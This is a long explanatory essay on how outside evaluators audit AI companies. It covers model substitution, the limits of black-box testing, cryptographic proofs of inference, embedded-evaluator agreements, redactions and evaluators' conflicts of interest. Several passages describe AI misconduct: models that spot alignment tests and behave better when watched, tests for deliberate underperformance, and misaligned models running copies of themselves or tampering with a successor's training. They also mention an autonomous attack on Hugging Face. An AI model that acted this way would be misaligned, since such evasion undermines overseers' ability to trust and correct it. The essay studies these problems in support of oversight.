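Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software designed to cheat on emissions tests. In the United States, the software detected official tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The car ran its pollution controls properly during the test, but on the road it emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

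The testing laboratories had accurate instruments and no reason to lie. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars fitted with measuring equipment on ordinary roads. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after US regulators threatened not to approve its next year's diesel models.

The equivalent in AI is model substitution, in which the auditor tests a different system from the one people use. This can happen without fraud. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, but the version tested was an experimental one tuned for conversation. Meta had mentioned this in its announcement, though LMArena thought Meta should have been clearer. The downloadable version later ranked around 32nd.

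A company could swap one model for another for several reasons. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a provider that charges for an expensive model and secretly runs a cheaper one. A company under audit might do something closer to what Volkswagen did and give the auditor a more cautious model than its customers get. It could also update the model the week after the audit.

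Volkswagen's engineers had to write the cheating software, but an AI model may learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it. When Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for deception and related behaviour, the model said in 22.1% of samples that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 17.3% for an earlier version of GPT-5.4. In one test of whether the model would deliberately underperform, GPT-5.5's rate was 52%. It got nearly everything right in that test, but a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. If so, even an auditor who has tested the right model can't be sure how it behaves in use.

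### What can questions alone prove?

In a black-box test, the auditor sends the model questions and sees its answers but can't look inside it. Computer scientists have studied whether such a test can be manipulation-proof, meaning that a company that passes it can't then behave quite differently without contradicting its own answers.

A few questions can be enough to audit a system if the system is simple. Suppose a lender approves everyone above some income and rejects everyone else. An auditor who asks about the middle of the income range, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on, can locate the cutoff to within a millionth of the range in 20 questions. The lender can't treat other applicants differently without breaking its own rule. Yan and Zhang developed this idea in *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022), where the auditor chooses questions that rule out as many unfair models as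 possible.

Large AI models aren't restricted to simple rules. Godinot and colleagues proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) that if a model can fit any data, no strategy for choosing audit questions estimates a property such as equal treatment of two groups better than picking questions at random. Choosing questions carefully helps only when the answer to one limits the possible answers to others. A very flexible model could answer 1,000 audit questions fairly and still treat everyone outside the audit unfairly.

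Random questions work well if the company can't tell them from ordinary use and keeps the same model afterwards. An auditor could then estimate the share of unfair decisions to within about three percentage points from 1,000 questions. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), Garcia Bourrée and colleagues considered a company that can tell the regulator's questions from ordinary use and changes only those answers. They showed that an auditor who checks the answers against a public dataset is easy to fool, because the company can look up what the auditor expects. An auditor with private knowledge of the right answers can limit how much unfairness the company hides.

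These proofs mostly concern fairness in decisions such as lending, where unfairness affects many people. Rare dangers are harder to find. If a model does something disastrous once in a million conversations, 1,000 random test conversations have about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. An auditor has to search for the triggers deliberately or study the model's internals, and both are much easier with the company's help.

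Auditors can sometimes copy the West Virginia researchers by opening an ordinary account, repeating the questions from the official test and comparing the answers. But this doesn't work for a model that only the company's employees can use.

### Proving which model answered

An auditor can use cryptography to detect substitution without being given the model. The company first publishes a commitment, which is a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The company can't later match that fingerprint to different weights. It can then attach to each answer a proof that the committed model produced it. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights.

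These proofs used to require too much computation for large models. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, described the overhead of existing systems as prohibitive and proposed a lighter kind of proof. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, instead compare compact fingerprints of a model's internal calculations. This method can detect unauthorised changes with little computation, but the checker needs a copy of the model, so it is less useful when the weights are secret.

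In *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a team from Anthropic and several outside institutions presented FlashProve, which produces proofs of inference for a large modern model. They suggest that such proofs could also help verify that companies obey rules on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, the model from the LMArena dispute. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, is about 19 megabytes, and a client can check it in about 17 seconds.

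Producing the proofs still takes about 72 times as much computing as running the model normally, and about 94 times under the heaviest load tested. No company would do that for every answer, but an auditor would need proofs for only a sample. If the company had to record its answers before learning which ones to prove, proving one in 1,000 would add around 7% to the computing it uses. A company that used the wrong model for 1% of its answers would have about a 95% chance of failing at least one of 300 random checks.

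FlashProve could therefore help with one of the two conditions for random testing, that the company keeps the same model afterwards. The auditor would also need proofs during the audit to confirm that the tested model matches the public commitment. Otherwise the company could commit to one model and show the auditor another.

The proof may also contain mistakes. FlashProve exists as a paper, a formal protocol checked by computer, and the code that runs, and Anthropic doesn't promise that all three match. It has published the code, so outsiders can look for errors in a tool that one of the measured parties helped to build.

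Even a perfect proof that the right weights produced an answer would not have settled the argument over GPT-5.5. AISI's difficulty was with the safeguards around the model, and such a proof doesn't establish that the right filters were switched on. It also wouldn't help with a model that recognises tests, since the same weights would behave well for the auditor and badly for someone else. And a company that keeps its strongest model for its own staff may never commit to that model unless someone else can require it to.

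## What may evaluators inside AI companies see and publish?

Outsiders can study a model that a company keeps for its own staff only if the company gives them access. Until recently, evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, the saved copy of a model that the company was about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise before release, while the company's own staff are using the model. For example, a misaligned model might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with its successor's training. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model doesn't reveal.

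Apollo cites as an example an attack that OpenAI's autonomous systems carried out on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose long before the final checkpoint, so Apollo believes a test at the end could not have caught it.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whether or not other companies did the same.

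According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same on 12 September. Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also called for embedded evaluators.

Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is much weaker than a promise of employee-like access, since a company could arguably keep it by hiring one evaluator to run one test.

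On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, which more than 100 people signed in a personal capacity. It set five conditions for credible embedded evaluation:

- Evaluators are independent, disclose their conflicts of interest and keep full editorial control of their reports.
- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and they may say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
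- Evaluators publish their findings, evidence and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- The company may not retaliate against an unflattering report, for example with a lawsuit, and the evaluators' funding continues after one.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior staff who assess similar risks, except to customers' sensitive data.

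Some of the signatories run evaluation groups, which would gain from secure funding and better access. But the conditions also address pressures that have biased audits elsewhere, and signatories such as Geoffrey Hinton have no evaluation business that would benefit.

OpenAI soon published its own list of four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle was that the company should have time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

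By October the companies and the evaluators were arguing over publication. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), two people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Yet Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own employees watch the embedded teams work, and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

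Barring evaluators from working inside more than one AI company would protect secrets, but someone who has worked inside two is best placed to notice that one has much weaker safeguards than the other. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, though it could send different people to each.

Redaction doesn't strictly break either promise about editorial independence, but it can remove evidence that would have persuaded a sceptical reader, even when the evaluator controls the report's wording.

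### What the agreements allow

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. The team of six can use almost the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). That is close to the access the Forum asked for. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions of some sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and in October it was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

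OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors and includes protocols on redaction, staff interviews and disclosure periods. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give the terms of each organisation's own agreement.

| Evaluator | Work | Access | Limits on publication |
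|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | Like an employee's | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice; four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence |
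| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Checkpoints, model outputs and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work; six weeks | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model; selected tests and transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
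| Goodfire at OpenAI | Studying models' internals to find and fix problems in training | The internals of OpenAI's models | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than an audit, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a report written mainly for the company does little to help a hospital or regulator decide whether to trust the company.

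Transluce's agreement has the most awkward restriction. Its staff can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, including its raw chain of thought (the text a model produces while working out an answer), but they can't publish results about it. If Apollo is right that the worst risks may arise during internal use, Transluce could find an important problem and be unable to tell the public. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would still learn of the problem, because it receives the complete report.

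Each member of Transluce's team also needs OpenAI's approval. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are sensible checks. But a company with this power could also reject a known critic and give security as the reason.

Delaying publication is easy to defend when a finding would teach attackers how to bypass a safeguard, and security researchers often give companies time to fix a flaw before publishing it. Delay is harder to defend when the finding is that the company trained a model carelessly, since readers gain nothing by waiting. A long delay could also mean that the report appears after a newer model has replaced the one it describes.

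The companies can end these arrangements fairly easily. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce are short, so OpenAI can let them lapse. Transluce says the two sides intend to begin a fuller assessment in early 2027, with details still to settle. Its six-week pilot starts in early December, so it will probably write its report on the pilot while negotiating the terms of that assessment. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but it could still lose the fuller assessment. Gyges argues that Anthropic could likewise revoke any authority METR has there.

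### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Transluce states that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes several researchers who think OpenAI has retreated from Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have narrow scopes and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff might discuss a problem months before it appeared in a formal document.

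Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He said auditors need employee-level access and shouldn't be "hired to do a specific job". Korbak may hold a grudge, but he knew well what outside evaluators need because he had been OpenAI's technical contact for two who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Two other fired safety employees had also worried that OpenAI was retreating.

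OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. The programme doesn't satisfy the promise Altman made on 12 September, but Mowshowitz thought it might well satisfy the White House Accord. He was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible groups without being forced to.

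Narrow access matters most when an evaluator finds nothing. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden tendency to work against its developer. If the tendency exists, an evaluator with full access would find it 80% of the time and one with narrow access would find it 20% of the time. Neither raises false alarms. A clean report from the evaluator with full access should lower the reader's estimate to about 17%, while one from the evaluator with narrow access should lower it only to about 44%.

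On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo saying that OpenAI had narrowed an AI safety pilot. Apollo warned that the limits could leave it unable to say whether the models might act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. It had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Such an explanation should stop readers from mistaking an inconclusive report for a reassuring one, though it doesn't give Apollo the missing evidence.

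### What employees tell an evaluator

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week during training. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may publish information from employee discussions only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation") or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

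The rule has a reasonable purpose. An engineer may misremember, or may know about only one of two monitoring systems. Readers can also rely more on a formal confirmation than on an anonymous remark, because OpenAI can't later say the engineer was mistaken. Financial auditors also ask a company's managers for written statements, though auditing standards don't treat those statements as enough evidence by themselves.

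But OpenAI decides which statements to confirm, so it could make the published evidence look more reassuring than what Apollo heard. Suppose Apollo hears 20 relevant statements, of which 12 are reassuring and 8 are worrying. OpenAI confirms all the reassuring ones and half the worrying ones, and Apollo can't prove the rest. Only 4 of the 16 statements in the report would then be worrying, or 25%, compared with 40% of those Apollo heard. The right to report a refusal partly corrects this. If readers know that OpenAI declined to confirm four statements, and suspect that all four were worrying, they can calculate the original 40%.

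Apollo can also publish if it finds independent proof, but its limited access makes this harder too. Without access to Slack, it can't look up what the engineer's colleagues wrote that week.

Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. An employee who wants to report a problem quietly would probably go to a journalist instead, or say nothing. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but this helps only if the assessor already knows whom to ask for.

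### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November report on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic is so far the best example of what an evaluator with extensive access can learn and publish. The speedup matters because if AI makes research faster, and that research produces better AI, progress could become too fast for people to control.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and use of AI. Anthropic paid METR nothing but gave it free use of its models. More than nine of the eleven weeks came before Anthropic announced employee-like access, so a later assessment might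 go deeper.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main measure, a 1.9-fold speed-up in benchmark scores, had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures could have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, it suggested, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the lower figure could be misleading.

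METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the rise, progress without AI would now be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR was very uncertain about this share and thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasised that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors.

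Anthropic's redactions removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Its agreement with METR let it redact any non-public information.

This right seems broader than the one Anthropic described in October, when EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic could require redactions of certain sensitive findings. "Any non-public information" covers nearly everything an evaluator would go inside a company to see. METR's assessment began in August, so it may have had older terms. The broader right also exceeds what the Forum's letter would allow, since not every private fact about a company is a critical interest.

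METR could say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

Readers can still check some of the report. They can judge METR's reasoning about the benchmark scores and see how the estimate changes under other assumptions. With some effort, they could make a similar comparison using public scores for released models. They can also see that METR's staff weren't unanimous, since Brinsa reports the doubling as the judgement of most of those who worked on the assessment.

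Outsiders can't check the claim about AI's share of the acceleration nearly as well. Public benchmark scores show that progress sped up, but not whether the cause was AI, more staff or more computing power. To separate these causes, outsiders would need the sort of internal data METR examined. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. A second opinion would help most with ambiguous evidence like this.

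News reports focused on the doubling. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", and called METR an "independent monitoring group". Someone who read only that summary would not know that the figure applied to well-specified tasks, or that Anthropic had decided how much of the evidence METR could show.

### The letter to Parliament

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic to ask about the basis for the redactions in METR's report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company couldn't give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White wrote that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers.

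White also conceded, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." The letter called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess, and said the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

Anthropic's agreement is some evidence that METR's answer is about right, because the company has seen everything METR saw. But Anthropic isn't a neutral judge. A finding that its research has sped up makes regulation more likely, but it may also appeal to the investors Anthropic was offering shares to that autumn.

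The refusal is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own proposals. White's letter mentions that Amodei had just called for laws that include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Legislators can't enforce such a limit without a way to measure that speed. METR has made the most detailed public attempt to measure it at a leading AI company, but the committee can't see most of the evidence METR found most useful.

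### Are the redactions justified?

Some redactions are hard to object to. If an evaluator finds a way to make a model explain how to build a weapon, nobody outside the company needs the exact wording. The Forum's letter allows redactions for security and public safety, so critics and companies mostly agree on these.

Anthropic's argument about helping rivals is also stronger than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets. If METR had seen a new method that lets AI agents run experiments twice as fast, publishing it could have helped every other developer speed up, and so worsened the danger METR was investigating.

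But the same redaction would also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more, and Anthropic's own staff may not be sure. Reuters cited a person familiar with past dealings with the companies, who said that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. The overlap is probably large for research acceleration, since a rival would most like to know the same facts that explain why Anthropic is getting faster.

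The argument is weaker against showing the evidence to a few people in confidence. A parliamentary committee can receive evidence privately, and Anthropic already works with the UK's AI Security Institute on the security of its models. Either might leak, the politicians perhaps more easily than the Institute, but there are options between telling only METR and telling everyone. OpenAI has accepted this to some extent by letting Transluce send its complete report to the Safety and Security Committee, which is independent of OpenAI's managers but still part of the foundation's board.

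Redactions could also expire, as the Forum proposes. A training method that is valuable in November may be common knowledge a year later, and readers could then check whether METR had judged the evidence well. The disclosure would come too late to affect decisions about the models METR studied, but the prospect of it would give METR and Anthropic a reason to be careful about what they say now.

### The comparison with bank examiners

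Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Like them, METR's team works on site and can follow the company's work over months, which should help the team notice problems that a short test would miss.

METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, as their disagreement over the early-warning threshold showed, whereas a bank examiner works for a public agency that can order the bank to change its behaviour.

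Bank examiners publish less than METR does. Their reports on individual banks are normally confidential, and the public usually learns of a problem only when the regulator takes formal action or the bank fails. That secrecy is easier to accept because the regulator reads the whole report and can act on it. METR depends on legislators, journalists and the company's own staff to act on its findings, so it loses more when the company removes evidence. NPR reports that METR's findings led to calls for new regulation, so publication can have some effect.

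Gyges thought in September that putting METR inside Anthropic was such an inadequate check that it looked like an attempt to evade oversight. But in November METR reported publicly that Anthropic may have crossed its own warning line, which a company trying to avoid scrutiny would hardly want its evaluator to say. At the New York Fed, by contrast, Carmen Segarra's disagreement with her superiors over Goldman Sachs became public through a lawsuit and secret recordings.

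But Gyges's point about revocable authority still holds. Goldman couldn't have told the New York Fed to stop examining it, whereas Anthropic could withdraw METR's access after a harsh report and would probably suffer little more than bad publicity.

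## What ties do AI evaluators have to the companies they evaluate?

METR takes no fees, but it would lose its access if it fell out with Anthropic. Accenture could lose both its fees and a much bigger business helping other companies use Claude. Goodfire has sold shares to Anthropic and now examines OpenAI's models. A rule that addresses one of these ties often doesn't address the others.

### Fees and free tokens

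SecureBio asks some for-profit companies to cover the cost of testing their models for biological risks, and does other assessments for free. It discloses in every public report whether it was paid, and never accepts a fee that depends on the results. An evaluator that only recovers its costs has less to lose by offending a client. It still has something to lose, though, because much of the cost of an assessment is presumably the salaries of the people doing it.

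METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access to their models and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Gyges objects that tokens are worth cash because they are the companies' main product. Gyges thinks METR could resell its supply for many millions of dollars, though Gyges is sure it never would.

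How much this matters depends on how METR uses the tokens. It needs some to test a model, just as a financial auditor needs access to a client's warehouse. Those tokens bring it little benefit beyond the test. But METR saves money when its engineers use free tokens to write their own software. It could remove that concern by paying for the tokens its engineers use this way, and it can probably afford to. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August 2026.

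### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

The evaluation work is a small part of Accenture's business. Under the partnership that Anthropic announced on 18 September 2026, Faculty will test Claude models and their safeguards, and assess whether the models behave as their developers intend. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Even if that $1 billion all went to Accenture in fees, it would average $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue, based on the $18 billion a quarter reported in Bloomberg's *Accenture Sees Work With Biggest AI Partners More Than Doubling* (2026).

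Accenture has more at stake in helping other businesses adopt AI. When it and Anthropic set up their joint business group in December 2025, Amodei said tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture Anthropic strike multi year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025) quotes Amodei calling this "our largest ever deployment". The two companies also planned joint products for finance, health care and the public sector, where compliance and data-handling rules had slowed AI adoption. A finding that Claude was unsafe would probably hurt sales most in those sectors. By March 2026 Accenture expected to more than double its work with partners such as Anthropic and OpenAI in the coming year.

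Accenture also uses the product it is evaluating, so under the usual definition it isn't quite a third party. Being a user gives it some reason to be strict, because its developers and clients would suffer if Claude Code leaked data or damaged software. But Accenture could settle such a problem privately with Anthropic, and it has little commercial reason to look for dangers that don't arise in office work, such as help with building a weapon.

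Anthropic argues, plausibly, that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will inform its evaluations. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic thinks a shared pool or governments should fund this work, but is paying Accenture directly because neither source of funding exists yet. A pool would end the direct payments, but Accenture would still have its Claude business.

### Goodfire's investors

Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025 as part of a $50 million funding round. If Anthropic still holds the shares, this could make Goodfire harder on OpenAI. But OpenAI is reportedly interested in buying Goodfire, which would give Goodfire's owners a reason to keep OpenAI happy while their staff examine its models, since OpenAI could abandon the purchase if Goodfire embarrassed it. The two pressures are unlikely to cancel out, because a sale of the whole company may be worth far more to its owners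 than one existing investor's goodwill.

Bak-Coleman contrasts the Goodfire case with the rules of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write guidelines for doctors. Both groups treat a tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a competing drug or device. Someone with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Under a similar rule in AI, Goodfire's researchers could explain what they found inside OpenAI's models, but someone else would judge whether the models are safe. Goodfire's present role is close to this, because it reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

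### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Many evaluators that refuse company money rely on charitable donations instead. METR can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. That rule blocks the most obvious way around a ban on fees, but it doesn't mention people who have only invested in those companies.

Gyges argues that investors in Anthropic have supported METR indirectly. Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, is the main source of charitable money for work on AI, and its primary funders are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic. The foundation funded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR split off in 2023. Gyges says METR has since mostly cut its ties to the foundation, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that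 Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving gave RAND this money on the understanding that it would reach METR, but admits having no proof. If there was no such understanding, the documented tie is modest. If the RAND grant is part of the $71 million, it is about a seventh of that total, and METR could keep operating without it.

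Other evaluators have donors with similar interests. Apollo Research received early grants from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan also reports that another $40 billion a year from the foundation depends on two companies going public.

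If so, evaluators who hope for some of that money will benefit from high share prices at AI companies. Suppose a donor plans to give away a stake worth $10 billion, and a harsh report just before the listing lowers its value by 1%. The donor then has $100 million less to give, which is more than METR raised in six months. This is still a weak incentive for any one evaluator, because the loss would be spread over everyone the donor supports. A donor who funds AI safety research also presumably wants to hear about dangers. Evaluators face a much more direct threat from clients, who can stop paying them if they dislike a report.

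Bak-Coleman thinks the public won't accept such fine distinctions, and asks how people would feel about evaluators of BP and Shell that took money from a charity called "Carboniferous Giving". Bak-Coleman also mentions the foundation funded by the tobacco company Philip Morris. That comparison is unfair to METR in one respect, since the foundation's money came from the company itself and METR refuses companies' money. The oil comparison is closer, and many readers would probably distrust those evaluators.

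Evaluators can at least name their donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists gifts of $70,000 or more, including two from Coefficient Giving of $22.7 million in October 2026 and $8.5 million in April 2025. Readers can see how heavily Epoch AI relies on one donor, but they have to look elsewhere to find out what that donor owns.

### Jobs and friendships

People also move between AI companies and the groups that evaluate them. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on whether AI could be dangerously persuasive, and is listed as a contributor to the system card for its GPT-4o model. Hewitt later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o.

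Both cases are less worrying than that of the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing it. Someone who has left a company no longer needs to please its managers and knows where to look for problems. But former employees may still have friends or shares in the company, and may not want to criticise their own earlier work. Hewitt's second project covered a different subject from the first, which reduces that last problem, but it involved the same model.

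Evaluators also share people with one another. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later worked for a charity that funds AI safety. These ties are not improper, but they mean that when two evaluators agree about a company, their agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks.

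METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks that if the law on accountants' independence applied, METR would probably have to recuse itself from evaluating Anthropic. Curi (2026) found in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives also consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. For example, one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack has a close family tie to someone who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR's spokesperson replied that the appointment came after the investigation ended.

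METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, includes a test for deciding when such ties matter. Staff are to write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the person concerned contributed to the assessment, then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read all this would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

This is close to the accountants' test of independence in appearance, and it usefully takes the person's role into account. A reader might not mind if someone seeking a job at Anthropic had only checked the arithmetic, but would probably mind if that person had drafted the conclusions. However, METR's staff have to imagine the outsider's reaction. In Moore and colleagues' experiment with the fictional company, people greatly underestimated how much their own role had biased them, and METR's staff might do the same. The quoted wording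 also covers only staff working on the assessment, so METR could follow it without considering its donors.

### What METR gave up to get access

METR has been more open than its critics about how the need for access affects its work. Its account accompanies its pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. The report examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission.

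Each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its private information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report about all four. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response, for accuracy or to add information. None of the companies had the right to approve the report, which was an improvement over some earlier agreements that required METR to get a company's approval to publish.

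METR also let each company withdraw silently at any time before the company approved the use of its private information. A company could therefore have read METR's private report on it, disliked the findings, and dropped out. If two of six companies had done this, the public report would look the same as it does now, with four participants.

METR said that it needs good working relationships with the companies and that this affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason. It also had "a relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, which would have been especially useful to a regulator or a business choosing a supplier.

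In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because it was hard to defend and not very relevant to the main findings. Careful authors drop such claims, so the omissions might be good practice, provided METR would also have left out a flattering claim with equally weak support. Readers cannot check whether it would have. METR stands by its conclusions.

A reader commented beneath the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR's record supports this. Of the 15 model evaluations on its website, it carried out 12 in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families, which anyone can download. METR can also evaluate public models from OpenAI or Anthropic without their help, but it needs their cooperation to see unreleased models or internal records.

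METR probably had to let companies leave silently to get four competitors to take part in something so new. The public may well have learned more from four companies on those terms than it would have from one company that couldn't leave silently. But now that Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly promised to admit evaluators, METR has less reason to offer the same terms again. It tentatively plans a similar exercise in late 2026 and wants clearer standards for what companies disclose.

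### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum wrote AEF-1 to set out when outsiders can call an evaluation independent. SecureBio, which helped to develop the standard, groups its requirements under five headings:

- The evaluator has enough access and resources for the work, and discloses it if it did not.
- The evaluator minimises conflicts of interest. The company does not control it, and no funding depends on its findings.
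- The evaluator chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the write-up.
- The report describes the methods and results in enough detail for readers to interpret them.
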